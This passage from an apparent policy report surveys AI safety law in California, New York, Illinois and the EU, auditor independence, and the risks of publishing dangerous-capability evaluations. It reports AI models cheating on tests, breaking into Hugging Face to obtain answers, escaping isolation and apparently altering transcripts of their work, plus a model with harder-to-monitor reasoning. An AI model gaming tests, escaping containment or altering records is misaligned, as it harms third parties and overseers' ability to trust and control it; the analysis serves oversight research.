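*Trust but Verify* leaves several choices to the officials who implement the law, including which companies it should cover and how much detail a framework needs. Requiring more detail could narrow the gap considerably. If California required frameworks to name a test, a budget and a score, outsiders could check whether each company kept its own promise, though the promises would still differ. The Carnegie report also recommends that the state improve its ability to conduct evaluations and ensure that the government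 receives enough information about serious incidents.

A law designed to collect evidence works badly if it misses the most informative events. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a broader bill earlier and thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed it. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, saying it based strict standards on a model's size without enough regard to where people would use the model.

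Newsom's position has since moved closer to Wiener's. On 18 November 2026, his administration recommended that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These proposals would close most of the gap in SB 53, but they leave open the hardest technical question, which is what the baseline standards should measure. On 7 December, state legislators introduced two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, to enact the recommendations. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), AB 1 would strengthen SB 53's enforcement, place outside evaluators inside the companies and lower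 the compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and requires large developers to register with the state and publish a safety framework. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

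Like Google DeepMind's thresholds, this definition describes the harm but doesn't give the test score that should cause concern. The developer estimates how much harm a test score implies, so another developer with the same results could assume fewer attacks and conclude that its model poses no catastrophic risk.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them fifteen days. New York's list of such incidents includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that physically injures no one, like the one at Hugging Face, might therefore not have to be reported under New York's law either, unless it fits another part of the definition.

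New York has a new office dedicated to the law within its Department of Financial Services. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the office's first full-time employee arrived only in September 2026. The office opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher fine makes it more expensive to keep ignoring the law, but it is still under 1% of revenue for any company large enough to have to register.

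Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An audit makes a company less likely to quietly ignore its own framework, but a company that made weak promises can pass by keeping them.

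### What the European Union can demand

The EU has the strongest powers of these governments. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate and reduce that risk, and they can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it must meet the Act's requirements another way.

The code doesn't set a common capability threshold either, but it limits how companies can define their own. Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company must therefore decide which further capabilities would worry it before a model has them. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cyberattack, the highest level in its 2025 framework, so a signatory in that position would have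 to define a higher one.

Signatories may also base tiers partly on propensity, which could cover a failure like GPT-6.1 Astra's, but the thresholds SB 53 requires concern only capabilities.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It has three main powers:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92 lets it run its own evaluations of a model, or appoint independent experts to do so.
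- Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, which can include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market.

A provider that ignores these powers risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, a much stronger deterrent than the American penalties. The maximum fine exceeds the $50 million cost in the earlier example for any company with a turnover above about $1.7 billion.

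A company in California can choose an easy test and report the result truthfully. Article 92 matters most because it lets the EU's AI Office check the measure itself by running a harder test. To do so, the office needs staff who can build and interpret one.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even with these powers, the Office enforces terms that it does little to define. The code specifies when providers must disclose something, but lets them decide what is relevant, how to describe it, and what counts as an adequate justification. A company can therefore satisfy the code while revealing very little.

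One of her examples is OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes in capability tests. She finds it defensible, but points out that it is a choice about which mistake to prefer, and that OpenAI presents it in its documentation like any other technical detail. In another example from the same document, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it considered the model's alignment the main safeguard. More testing could show how much harder monitoring had become, but not how much of a loss is acceptable.

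Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish its own list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such judgements. Each provider would then have to place its decisions on the list and give its reasons. Regulators could compare companies and notice when one consistently differs from the rest, without dictating the decisions themselves. The proposal is modest and could work even while the science is unsettled, but it wouldn't produce a common threshold. Two companies could clearly explain why they set different thresholds, and the less careful one could still release its model.

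Her criticism is strongest for the documents that companies write themselves. She also doubts that more outside evaluators would help, because they would still grade models against the providers' standards. But under Article 92, the AI Office can choose its own tests and score them without accepting a company's definition of success. It would still have to justify any correction it requested, and without a common threshold, a company could argue that its own threshold was just as reasonable.

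### Independent auditors and their limits

Support for outside checks grew quickly after the security incidents of mid-2026. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a September letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement in favour of independent evaluation, and the heads of leading AI companies also committed to it.

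Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publishing more information can't produce enough trust by itself, because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Companies in other industries already let outsiders examine their private records, and the public sees the conclusion. A frontier AI auditor would check a developer's claims about its safeguards in the same way, including for models that the developer uses only internally. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, among them METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the outcome, though their argument doesn't depend on who does the auditing.

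The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At Level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

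Access is the most immediate limit on auditors. To judge whether a company ran a fair test, an auditor may need to examine training records, interview staff and test the model without its safeguards. Today companies usually negotiate the terms of access themselves, and they can withhold it. Anthropic did not give the British AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes, though Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. Such a promise is useful, but a company that decides when to admit auditors can still keep them from seeing particular models.

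Payment is harder to fix, because evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies they assess, and a critical report could lose them the next contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, said evaluators had told her that they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". This conflict can make a report milder without anyone lying. An auditor might leave a doubtful finding out of the summary, or interpret a close result in the company's favour. Many threshold results are close, so these small choices could decide whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold.

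Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period when they move between a developer and an auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. For example, a regulator could collect the fee and assign the auditor, so that the developer could not reward a lenient auditor with more work. Changing who pays would remove only part of the conflict, because even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the developer for access.

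California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the register must exist by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. A software industry association objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability. But neither SB 53 nor the two new laws require frontier developers to have their capability tests audited.

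Few people can do this work, and they often move between the organisations involved. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and another has joined Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge that regulators badly need, but they also mean that an official or auditor may be judging a past or future employer. A long waiting period between such jobs would reduce this conflict of interest but worsen the shortage of qualified people.

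Even a good audit can go out of date quickly. OpenAI released at least five major models between February and November 2026, so a yearly audit like the one in Illinois could miss most of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, combined with new checks after every major release or serious incident. They would also let auditors choose their own metrics instead of only confirming that the company had applied its metrics correctly. Without that freedom, an auditor could certify that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework's threshold was far too high.

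## What publishing an evaluation reveals and what it makes possible

An auditor who replaces a company's test with a better one still has to decide how much of the new test to publish. Testers can publish some parts of an evaluation without the others. These parts are the threat model, which describes the harm that worries the testers and how someone might cause it; the test itself, made up of tasks and answers; the elicitation method, which includes the prompts, tools and budget; and the results, which consist of the scores and model names.

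| Part | A checker can | A misuser can | A rival developer can | A model in training can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Judge whether the test covers the real danger | Learn which attacks experts fear | Copy the choice of what to test | Learn little of use |
| Tasks | Rerun the test and look for faulty questions | Find hazardous details, mainly in biology | Practise on them | Memorise them |
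| Answers | Check the scoring | Find a step they were missing | Use them as training data | Repeat them without having the skill |
| Elicitation method | See whether the testers tried hard enough | Get the same performance from the model | Build better agents | Learn little, unless developers train it on the transcripts |
| Scores | Compare the result with a threshold | See which attacks AI helps with | See how far behind it is | Learn nothing directly |
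| Model names | Retest the same version | Choose a model | See which competitor to chase | Learn nothing directly |

Publishing test scores together with the names of the models is riskier than publishing either alone. Researchers need both to repeat a test, but so does anyone looking for the model that is easiest to abuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests how well models' safeguards resist attack and grades each system overall. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs it, withholds each system's results for particular hazards and kinds of attack because nobody can take back a published result. It expects to publish the results on child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts said they would help organisations that respond to it.

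### Hazardous content and unwanted attention

Publishing an evaluation can cause harm in five main ways: by including hazardous content in the tasks, drawing attention to a danger, spreading elicitation methods, speeding up AI progress, and letting models learn the test. The first two are familiar from biology. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) defines an "information hazard" as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives examples such as detailed information on acquiring a weapon or completing a critical part of an attack.

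A question on an alarming topic may be harmless to publish if its answer is in standard textbooks. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece is of little use while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish. The hazard also depends on the likely attackers. A few sophisticated groups probably know the easy pieces already, but if the attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never have found even an easy piece. Company thresholds for biology are largely about novices, so testers have reason to be careful even with fairly ordinary information.

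So far, the record on publishing dangerous findings consists of disputes about what might happen. In 2001, Australian researchers published their discovery that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Some experts thought the paper should not have been published, while others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Ten years later, an American advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on making bird flu more transmissible, and that dispute was never settled either. Lewis and colleagues report no attack based on this research, and there is no well-documented case of an attacker learning a step they lacked from an AI test.

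Attention hazard has better historical support. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers considered the weapons useful and began developing its own, which it used in the Second World War. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. Neither announcement contained technical detail, so removing the hazardous questions from a test would not prevent this kind of harm. Trying to keep a result secret at a late stage can make the harm worse, because a public argument about whether to release the result also draws attention to it.

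### Elicitation methods and faster progress

A published elicitation method lets other testers check whether a low score came from a weak model or a poor setup. Anyone else who can use the model can also apply the method. AISI's finding that larger token budgets greatly improve cyber performance is as useful to an attacker as to a regulator. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats some research on dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more of these capabilities could be sensitive to share. There is little public evidence of attackers copying testers' methods, though this would be hard to detect.

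Rival developers can also use what a published evaluation reveals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full disclosure about training data, even to outside evaluators, could show competitors how a company selects its data and trains its models for safety.

A rival may also work faster simply because a result shows that it is behind. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, discusses two possible cases. In one, Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, and published summaries of its benchmark results. OpenAI soon expanded its programme for giving vetted security specialists access to its models. But that programme had existed since February, and nothing public shows that the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Giving defenders more access is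 also different from trying to build a stronger model sooner.

OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a leading developer will redirect research quickly on news of someone else's progress. However, the news was a rumour about mathematics, so the case is only indirect evidence of how developers respond to published safety tests.

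### Contamination and training to the test

The evidence is strongest for contamination. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks, drawn from real bug reports, that developers widely used to measure progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them.

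Keeping the benchmark secret might not have prevented this, because the bug reports and fixes were already public. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination:

- Direct: the questions or answers are in the training data.
- Derivative: the test is private, but the public documents behind it are in the training data.
- Temporal: the test asks for a prediction, but the outcome was known before the model's training ended.
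- Distributional: the questions are new, but they follow a pattern so common in training that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- Acquired: the model finds the answers during the test, for example in leftover files or on the web.

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how far a model may go to get answers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were taking a freely available cyber test and correctly inferred that Hugging Face held the solutions. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them an answer key. Angulo and colleagues treat the break-in mainly as proof that a capable model can escape the isolation meant to contain it.

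Contamination affects different safety tests in opposite ways. On a test of dangerous capability, memorised answers raise the score, so a developer may apply safeguards the model does not need, which is wasteful but fairly safe. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, training on the questions makes the model look safer than it is. A developer could also lower a model's score on WMDP, a published benchmark of hazardous knowledge, by training the model to forget the exact questions while leaving related knowledge intact. The SWE-bench evidence shows that models had seen the tasks, but not that any developer trained on them deliberately.

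### Errors, replication, adoption and trust

The same SWE-bench investigation shows why people want to inspect tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the flawed tasks rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the task description never mentioned. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score on all 500 would be 83.6%, barely above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. Flaws in the test may therefore explain most of what looked like a limit on the models' ability.

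These flaws remained after an earlier review in which three experts checked every task. A private test that fewer people have examined could easily contain as many. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, found the flaws itself, but anyone can check its criticism because the tasks are public.

In one case from biology, secrecy delayed a correction. In 2013, researchers identified what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from attackers, which also severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. Lewis and colleagues recount that other laboratories eventually received samples, and their results, published in 2016, contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the toxin's resistance to antitoxins.

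Outsiders with private access to evidence can sometimes find errors without full publication. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and a survey that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It found weaknesses in the survey and also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration at an earlier stage. Readers without METR's access could not repeat the check.

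Most developers and testers publish too little for others to replicate their results. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine model documentation, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Of the 38 documents in the final analysis, only 13% fully described the elicitation budget and related settings, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed, so these figures are rough. Publishing only a score carries some of the risk of disclosure, because a rival can learn that it is behind, but brings little of the scientific benefit, because others can't tell how to reproduce the result.

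Publication also lets other developers use existing tests instead of building every one themselves. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2026) cites five public benchmarks of biological and cyber ability, including WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, in its assessment of a Meta model. Shared tests make companies easier to compare, but they also spread weak measures, such as WMDP and LAB-Bench, which are largely saturated.

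*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that even confirming that an independent review took place gives the public some limited reassurance. Without the findings, however, readers cannot tell whether the developer fixed the problems the reviewers found.

### Christiano's argument for sharing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start the group now called METR, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that the benefits of sharing information about language-model agents are much larger than the drawbacks. These agents use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. He wanted testers to share their tasks, results and observations, along with small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. His main concern was AI taking control from people, so his argument has little bearing on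 publishing details that would help someone build a weapon.

One argument for publishing evaluations is that people handle risk better when they understand what AI can do. Developers who underestimate a model will protect it poorly, and governments respond to capabilities they can see. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent. Later events partly support him. Capability thresholds now depend on test results, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that public benchmarks and expert assessments had led Epoch to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had even better information about its own models and still failed to contain them, so understanding a capability does not guarantee adequate precautions.

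Christiano then argues that sharing adds little to the speed of progress. Many people were already working as fast as they could, and more money or enthusiasm would bring diminishing returns. The people building models also knew well what the models could do, so publication would mostly inform everyone else. General methods are also hard to keep secret. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that models do better when they reason step by step. On this basis, he makes what he calls "a wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. No calculation supports the ratio, but even if he has overestimated the benefits fourfold, they would still exceed the harm. The Navier–Stokes episode weakens the claim that the people building models have little to learn, since a leading developer changed its plans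 after hearing a rumour.

Speeding up progress also looks less harmful if it means slower progress later. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and far less on agents, so easy improvements in agents remained available, and Christiano expected someone to make them eventually. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day would slow it by half a day later, when the most obvious improvements were gone, and that a day of safety research would then be worth about twice as much. On those figures, the gain (0.5 × 2) cancels the loss of one day. He thought the extra time for policy would be worth even more, which would make the trade favourable. But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible, and at 0 nothing would offset the lost day. Developers now invest heavily in agents, so this part of the argument is weaker than it was in 2023.

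The most disputed claim is that language-model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Christiano expected these agents to break a task into steps that people could understand and judge. Developers could then build useful systems from weaker models, and he thought agents might reach human-level usefulness before they began seriously cheating to get rewards. Critics replied at the time that this described only one kind of agent. They expected developers to train agents on whole tasks through reinforcement learning, which makes it harder for people to see how a model reaches its results.

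The critics' forecast has proved more accurate. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI's models broke into another company while trying to cheat on a test. Angulo and colleagues note that investigators of that incident found that the transcripts of the models' work had been altered. Christiano can fairly reply that developers did not build the kind of agent he favoured, but then his claim offers little reason to be relaxed about improving the agents they did build.

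In his replies to critics, Christiano said that sharing could be justified either because understanding capabilities is valuable or because better agents are safer. One critic who rejected the second reason still thought that sharing was probably good overall. Another distinguished testing an agent that people would soon build anyway from building a better one just to see what it could do, which may create the capability that the test is meant to measure.

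### A survey on the risks of acceleration

Christiano believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tested a similar belief in 2023 before inviting proposals for research on the real-world abilities of language models. Open Philanthropy argued that almost no existing benchmarks measured progress towards the most extreme capabilities. Cotra expected better measurements to speed up AI, but thought the benefits outweighed this.

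She was concerned about the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each take a risky action alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to act, even if nearly everyone else thinks it harmful. She therefore asked 47 senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI whether the funding would do more good than harm, and sent them a short summary of the arguments. Thirty replied:

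| Overall view of the funding | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who did not respond had been opposed, a majority (25 of 47, or 53%) would have been in favour. Support was less enthusiastic than the totals suggest, though, and 11 respondents said their first instinct was that they were torn. One of the undecided, Nate Soares, thought there was a good chance that evaluations would give a false sense of security, and he doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to a dangerous result.

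The survey's design probably favoured a positive answer. Cotra chose the participants, told them that she wanted to launch the programme and gave her own view before asking for theirs. The survey was not anonymous, and she worked for a major funder of the field. She also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, whose organisation ran the evaluations that inspired the programme, and she excluded that organisation from applying. The survey is good evidence that she was not acting against a consensus among these specialists, but much weaker evidence that publication is safe, particularly since it asked about funding research on general abilities rather than publishing tests of dangerous ones.

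### How rivals respond to what they learn

Public knowledge of capabilities could make a race more dangerous or less so. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. State i beats state j with probability

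P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states. The number m measures how much a lead in the race matters. Luck largely determines the winner when m is low, but a small lead is nearly enough to win when m is high.

Suppose two equally capable states start with full safety and value only their own success. Each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one cuts its safety to 0.9 when m is 1, its chance of winning rises to only 52% and its chance of winning safely falls to 47%, so the cut is not worthwhile. When m is 20, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 88% and its chance of winning safely to 79%, so its rival has to respond. In the model's equilibrium, both states end up with a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

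Information matters because it may show rivals that they are far apart. With m still at 20, a state that leads by about 0.55 in capability can choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to about 54%. Publishing capabilities therefore makes close races more dangerous and unequal ones safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over both possibilities, public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave worse results for openness, partly because the leader always wins in that model.

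Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own. Nobody has measured m for AI. A safety evaluation also differs from the public information in their model, because it reveals one developer's abilities and can help others prevent harm.

Ding models that situation more closely. A developer finds a verifiable danger and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders but also suggests to a rival that the developer may be ahead. Advanced developers have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In one invented example, the rival accelerates after about 61% of public warnings. When developers can also warn defenders confidentially, that share falls to 8%, and the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

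The model is somewhat reassuring about voluntary warnings. If a developer's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also harm it, the developer will publish only when the help to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster rival. But a developer that also benefits from publicity might publish a warning that makes everyone less safe. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If he was right, the reassurance would not apply to that warning.

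### Why biology, cyber and AI research differ

In biology, hazardous content is the main reason to limit publication. New treatments can take years to develop, so an attacker may benefit from a disclosure long before defenders do. The tests still need outside scrutiny because they are weak measures of real ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple clues such as sequence length. Experts need to see the tasks to find such shortcuts, but the tasks don't have to be public.

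Cyber tests often use flaws that are already public, so publishing the tasks usually gives attackers less new information. For the same reason, even a secret test may be contaminated from the start. *MiST* (2026), which describes training a model for security work, notes that developers often draw cyber benchmarks and training data from the same public material, so the researchers filtered overlapping text out of their training data. Working attacks on unrepaired flaws are much more dangerous to publish. But defenders can often repair software soon after learning of a flaw, so warning them privately first and publishing later can work better than permanent secrecy.

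Tests of AI research rarely contain anything a criminal could use. They are hazardous mainly because they measure a skill that rival developers want to improve. Rivals can train on a good test, and they can learn from a high score that an approach is worth pursuing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is most dangerous when a race is decisive, and the race to automate AI research may be unusually decisive if a small lead helps a company build its next model faster. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment of the company's research acceleration reflected the same concern about rivals.

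## How evaluators disclose part of a test and withhold the rest

Redacting a report, as Anthropic did with METR's, is one of several ways to publish part of an evaluation. A tester can also post questions without answers, publish a sample of the tasks, share the test with approved researchers, or release only a score. The best choice depends on whether the tester is most worried about attackers, rival developers or models that memorise the test.

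The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers, drawing on discussions among the Forum's member companies.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general method, participants' expertise, models tested, headline results, limitations, and full results on public benchmarks |
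| Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and how testers improved the model's performance |
| Private | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | Ways to get hazardous output from a particular model, data used to train it for biology tests, and private question sets |

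Suppose a model answers 60% of a private set of virology questions correctly after extra training. The developer would publish that score, the experts' score on the same questions and one example question with the virus's name removed. It would give the trusted network an outline of the attack scenario and the extra training. The questions, the training data and any prompt that defeats the model's safeguards would stay private. The developer could share such a prompt more widely once it had fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

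The tiers allow information to reach a wider group only when there is high confidence that it won't help an attacker. But the companies that shaped this guidance also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and the forum recommends keeping training data private because of both proprietary concerns and the risk of misuse. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a particular detail was left out for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse.

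Elicitation methods are the most disputed item. Many experts wanted developers to publish them, but the forum found too little agreement to put them in the public tier. It suggests that developers could instead publish the hours they spent on elicitation or the general kind of tool they used. A token budget would also fit this compromise and is often more informative, because it can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

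The trusted network includes other AI developers. Including them makes sense for details about pathogens, because they need to test their own models, but for automated AI research it would give the most sensitive information to the rivals who could use it.

### When the result changes what is safe to publish

Eight of the 18 kinds of information the forum lists can move to another tier depending on the result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. Such a claim can justify weaker safeguards, so outsiders need to be able to challenge it, and publishing an evaluation that found no dangerous ability reveals less hazardous detail. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer could keep most of the hazardous detail private and publish the overall level of risk.

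This distinction is sensible because readers can accept a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety only if they know how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability.

A question about a dangerous procedure is just as hazardous to publish if today's model gets it wrong, and the tester will probably want to reuse it on the next model. When a model fails a test, any extra openness should therefore apply mainly to the elicitation method, the budget, the human comparison and the model's failed attempts, while hazardous tasks stay private.

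The distinction between claims of inability and findings of ability does not cover every case. OpenAI treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule the capability out, but it had not shown whether the model had the capability. If developers could publish little in such cases, outsiders could not tell a cautious rating from a well-supported one.

### Deciding before the results arrive

A developer that decides what to publish after seeing the result may be tempted to withhold an embarrassing score by calling it an information hazard. The research organisation RAND has a procedure that starts before there are results. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes its two forms, which have 26 questions in all. Researchers fill in the first, which takes under half an hour, with their project proposal. They complete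 the second within eight weeks of starting the project, or by its midpoint if that comes sooner, and repeat both before publication.

The forms ask who could misuse the information, how badly, and what benefits would be lost by withholding it. Researchers score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a five-by-five grid turns the averages into one of four recommendations:

- Low risk: carry out the research and publish it.
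- Intermediate risk: publish the results without hazardous methods or data.
- High risk: share the results only with people who need them.
- Critical risk: do not do the research.

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls into the intermediate group. The procedure suits dangerous-capability tests because it treats creating information and publishing it as separate decisions. A private test can still leak, so sometimes the safest choice is not to write it. Sharing it privately also has limits because, according to one expert RAND consulted, a researcher has little control over information after giving it to a government.

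The grid is crude for rare catastrophes. Atanda and colleagues warn that it puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same likelihood category. For a harm of $10 billion, the expected loss is $1 million at the lower probability and $100 million at the higher one. They recommend calculating expected harm directly for such cases. The organisation also makes final decisions internally, so an outsider must trust the institution that did the research.

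### Public, partly private and hashed tests

The WMDP Benchmark publishes all its questions and answers. To limit the hazard, it tests knowledge close to the dangerous steps instead of the steps themselves, and excludes sensitive material. Anyone can rerun the test and find its faults, but they can also train a model on it.

FutureHouse published most of LAB-Bench and kept a smaller part private. If a model does much better on the public part, its training data probably included those questions. Suppose a model scores 80% on 400 public questions and 60% on 100 private ones of similar difficulty. A gap that wide would almost never arise by chance, but a gap of 5 points easily could. A small private set can therefore expose heavy contamination but may miss a modest amount.

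Hashing lets a tester publish every question while hiding the answers. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. The method has four steps:

1. The tester writes questions that each have one exact answer, and fixes how to write it, such as in lower case without spaces.
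2. The tester joins each answer to its question, hashes the combined text, and publishes the question and the hash.
3. A developer puts the question to its model, writes the model's answer in the same format, and hashes it with the question.
4. If the two hashes match, the model's answer is correct.

The developer can score its model without sending anything to the tester, and training a model on the published page will not expose it to the answers.

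Anyone can try to find a hashed answer by hashing guesses until one matches. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four tries. If the answer is one of 10,000 species names, an ordinary computer can try them all in well under a second. The tester can choose a deliberately slow hash function, but at one second per guess, the whole list still takes less than three hours. At that speed, trying a trillion possible answers would take about 32,000 years on one computer, or about three years on 10,000 computers.

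A tester can make short answers harder to guess by hashing several together. Ten multiple-choice answers with four options each have 1,048,576 possible combinations, which would take 12 days to try at one per second. But the model then gets credit only if all ten are right, so a model that answers nine correctly scores the same as one that answers none correctly.

For hazardous questions, a hash creates another risk because an attacker can use it to confirm a guess. Suppose a model gives an attacker 100 plausible answers and one is correct. Without the published hash, the attacker may be unable to tell which, but with it could find the answer in under two minutes. Hashing works best when the answers are hard to guess and would do little harm if someone found them. It does not work for open-ended tasks because two correct answers rarely use the same words.

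### Samples and standard reports

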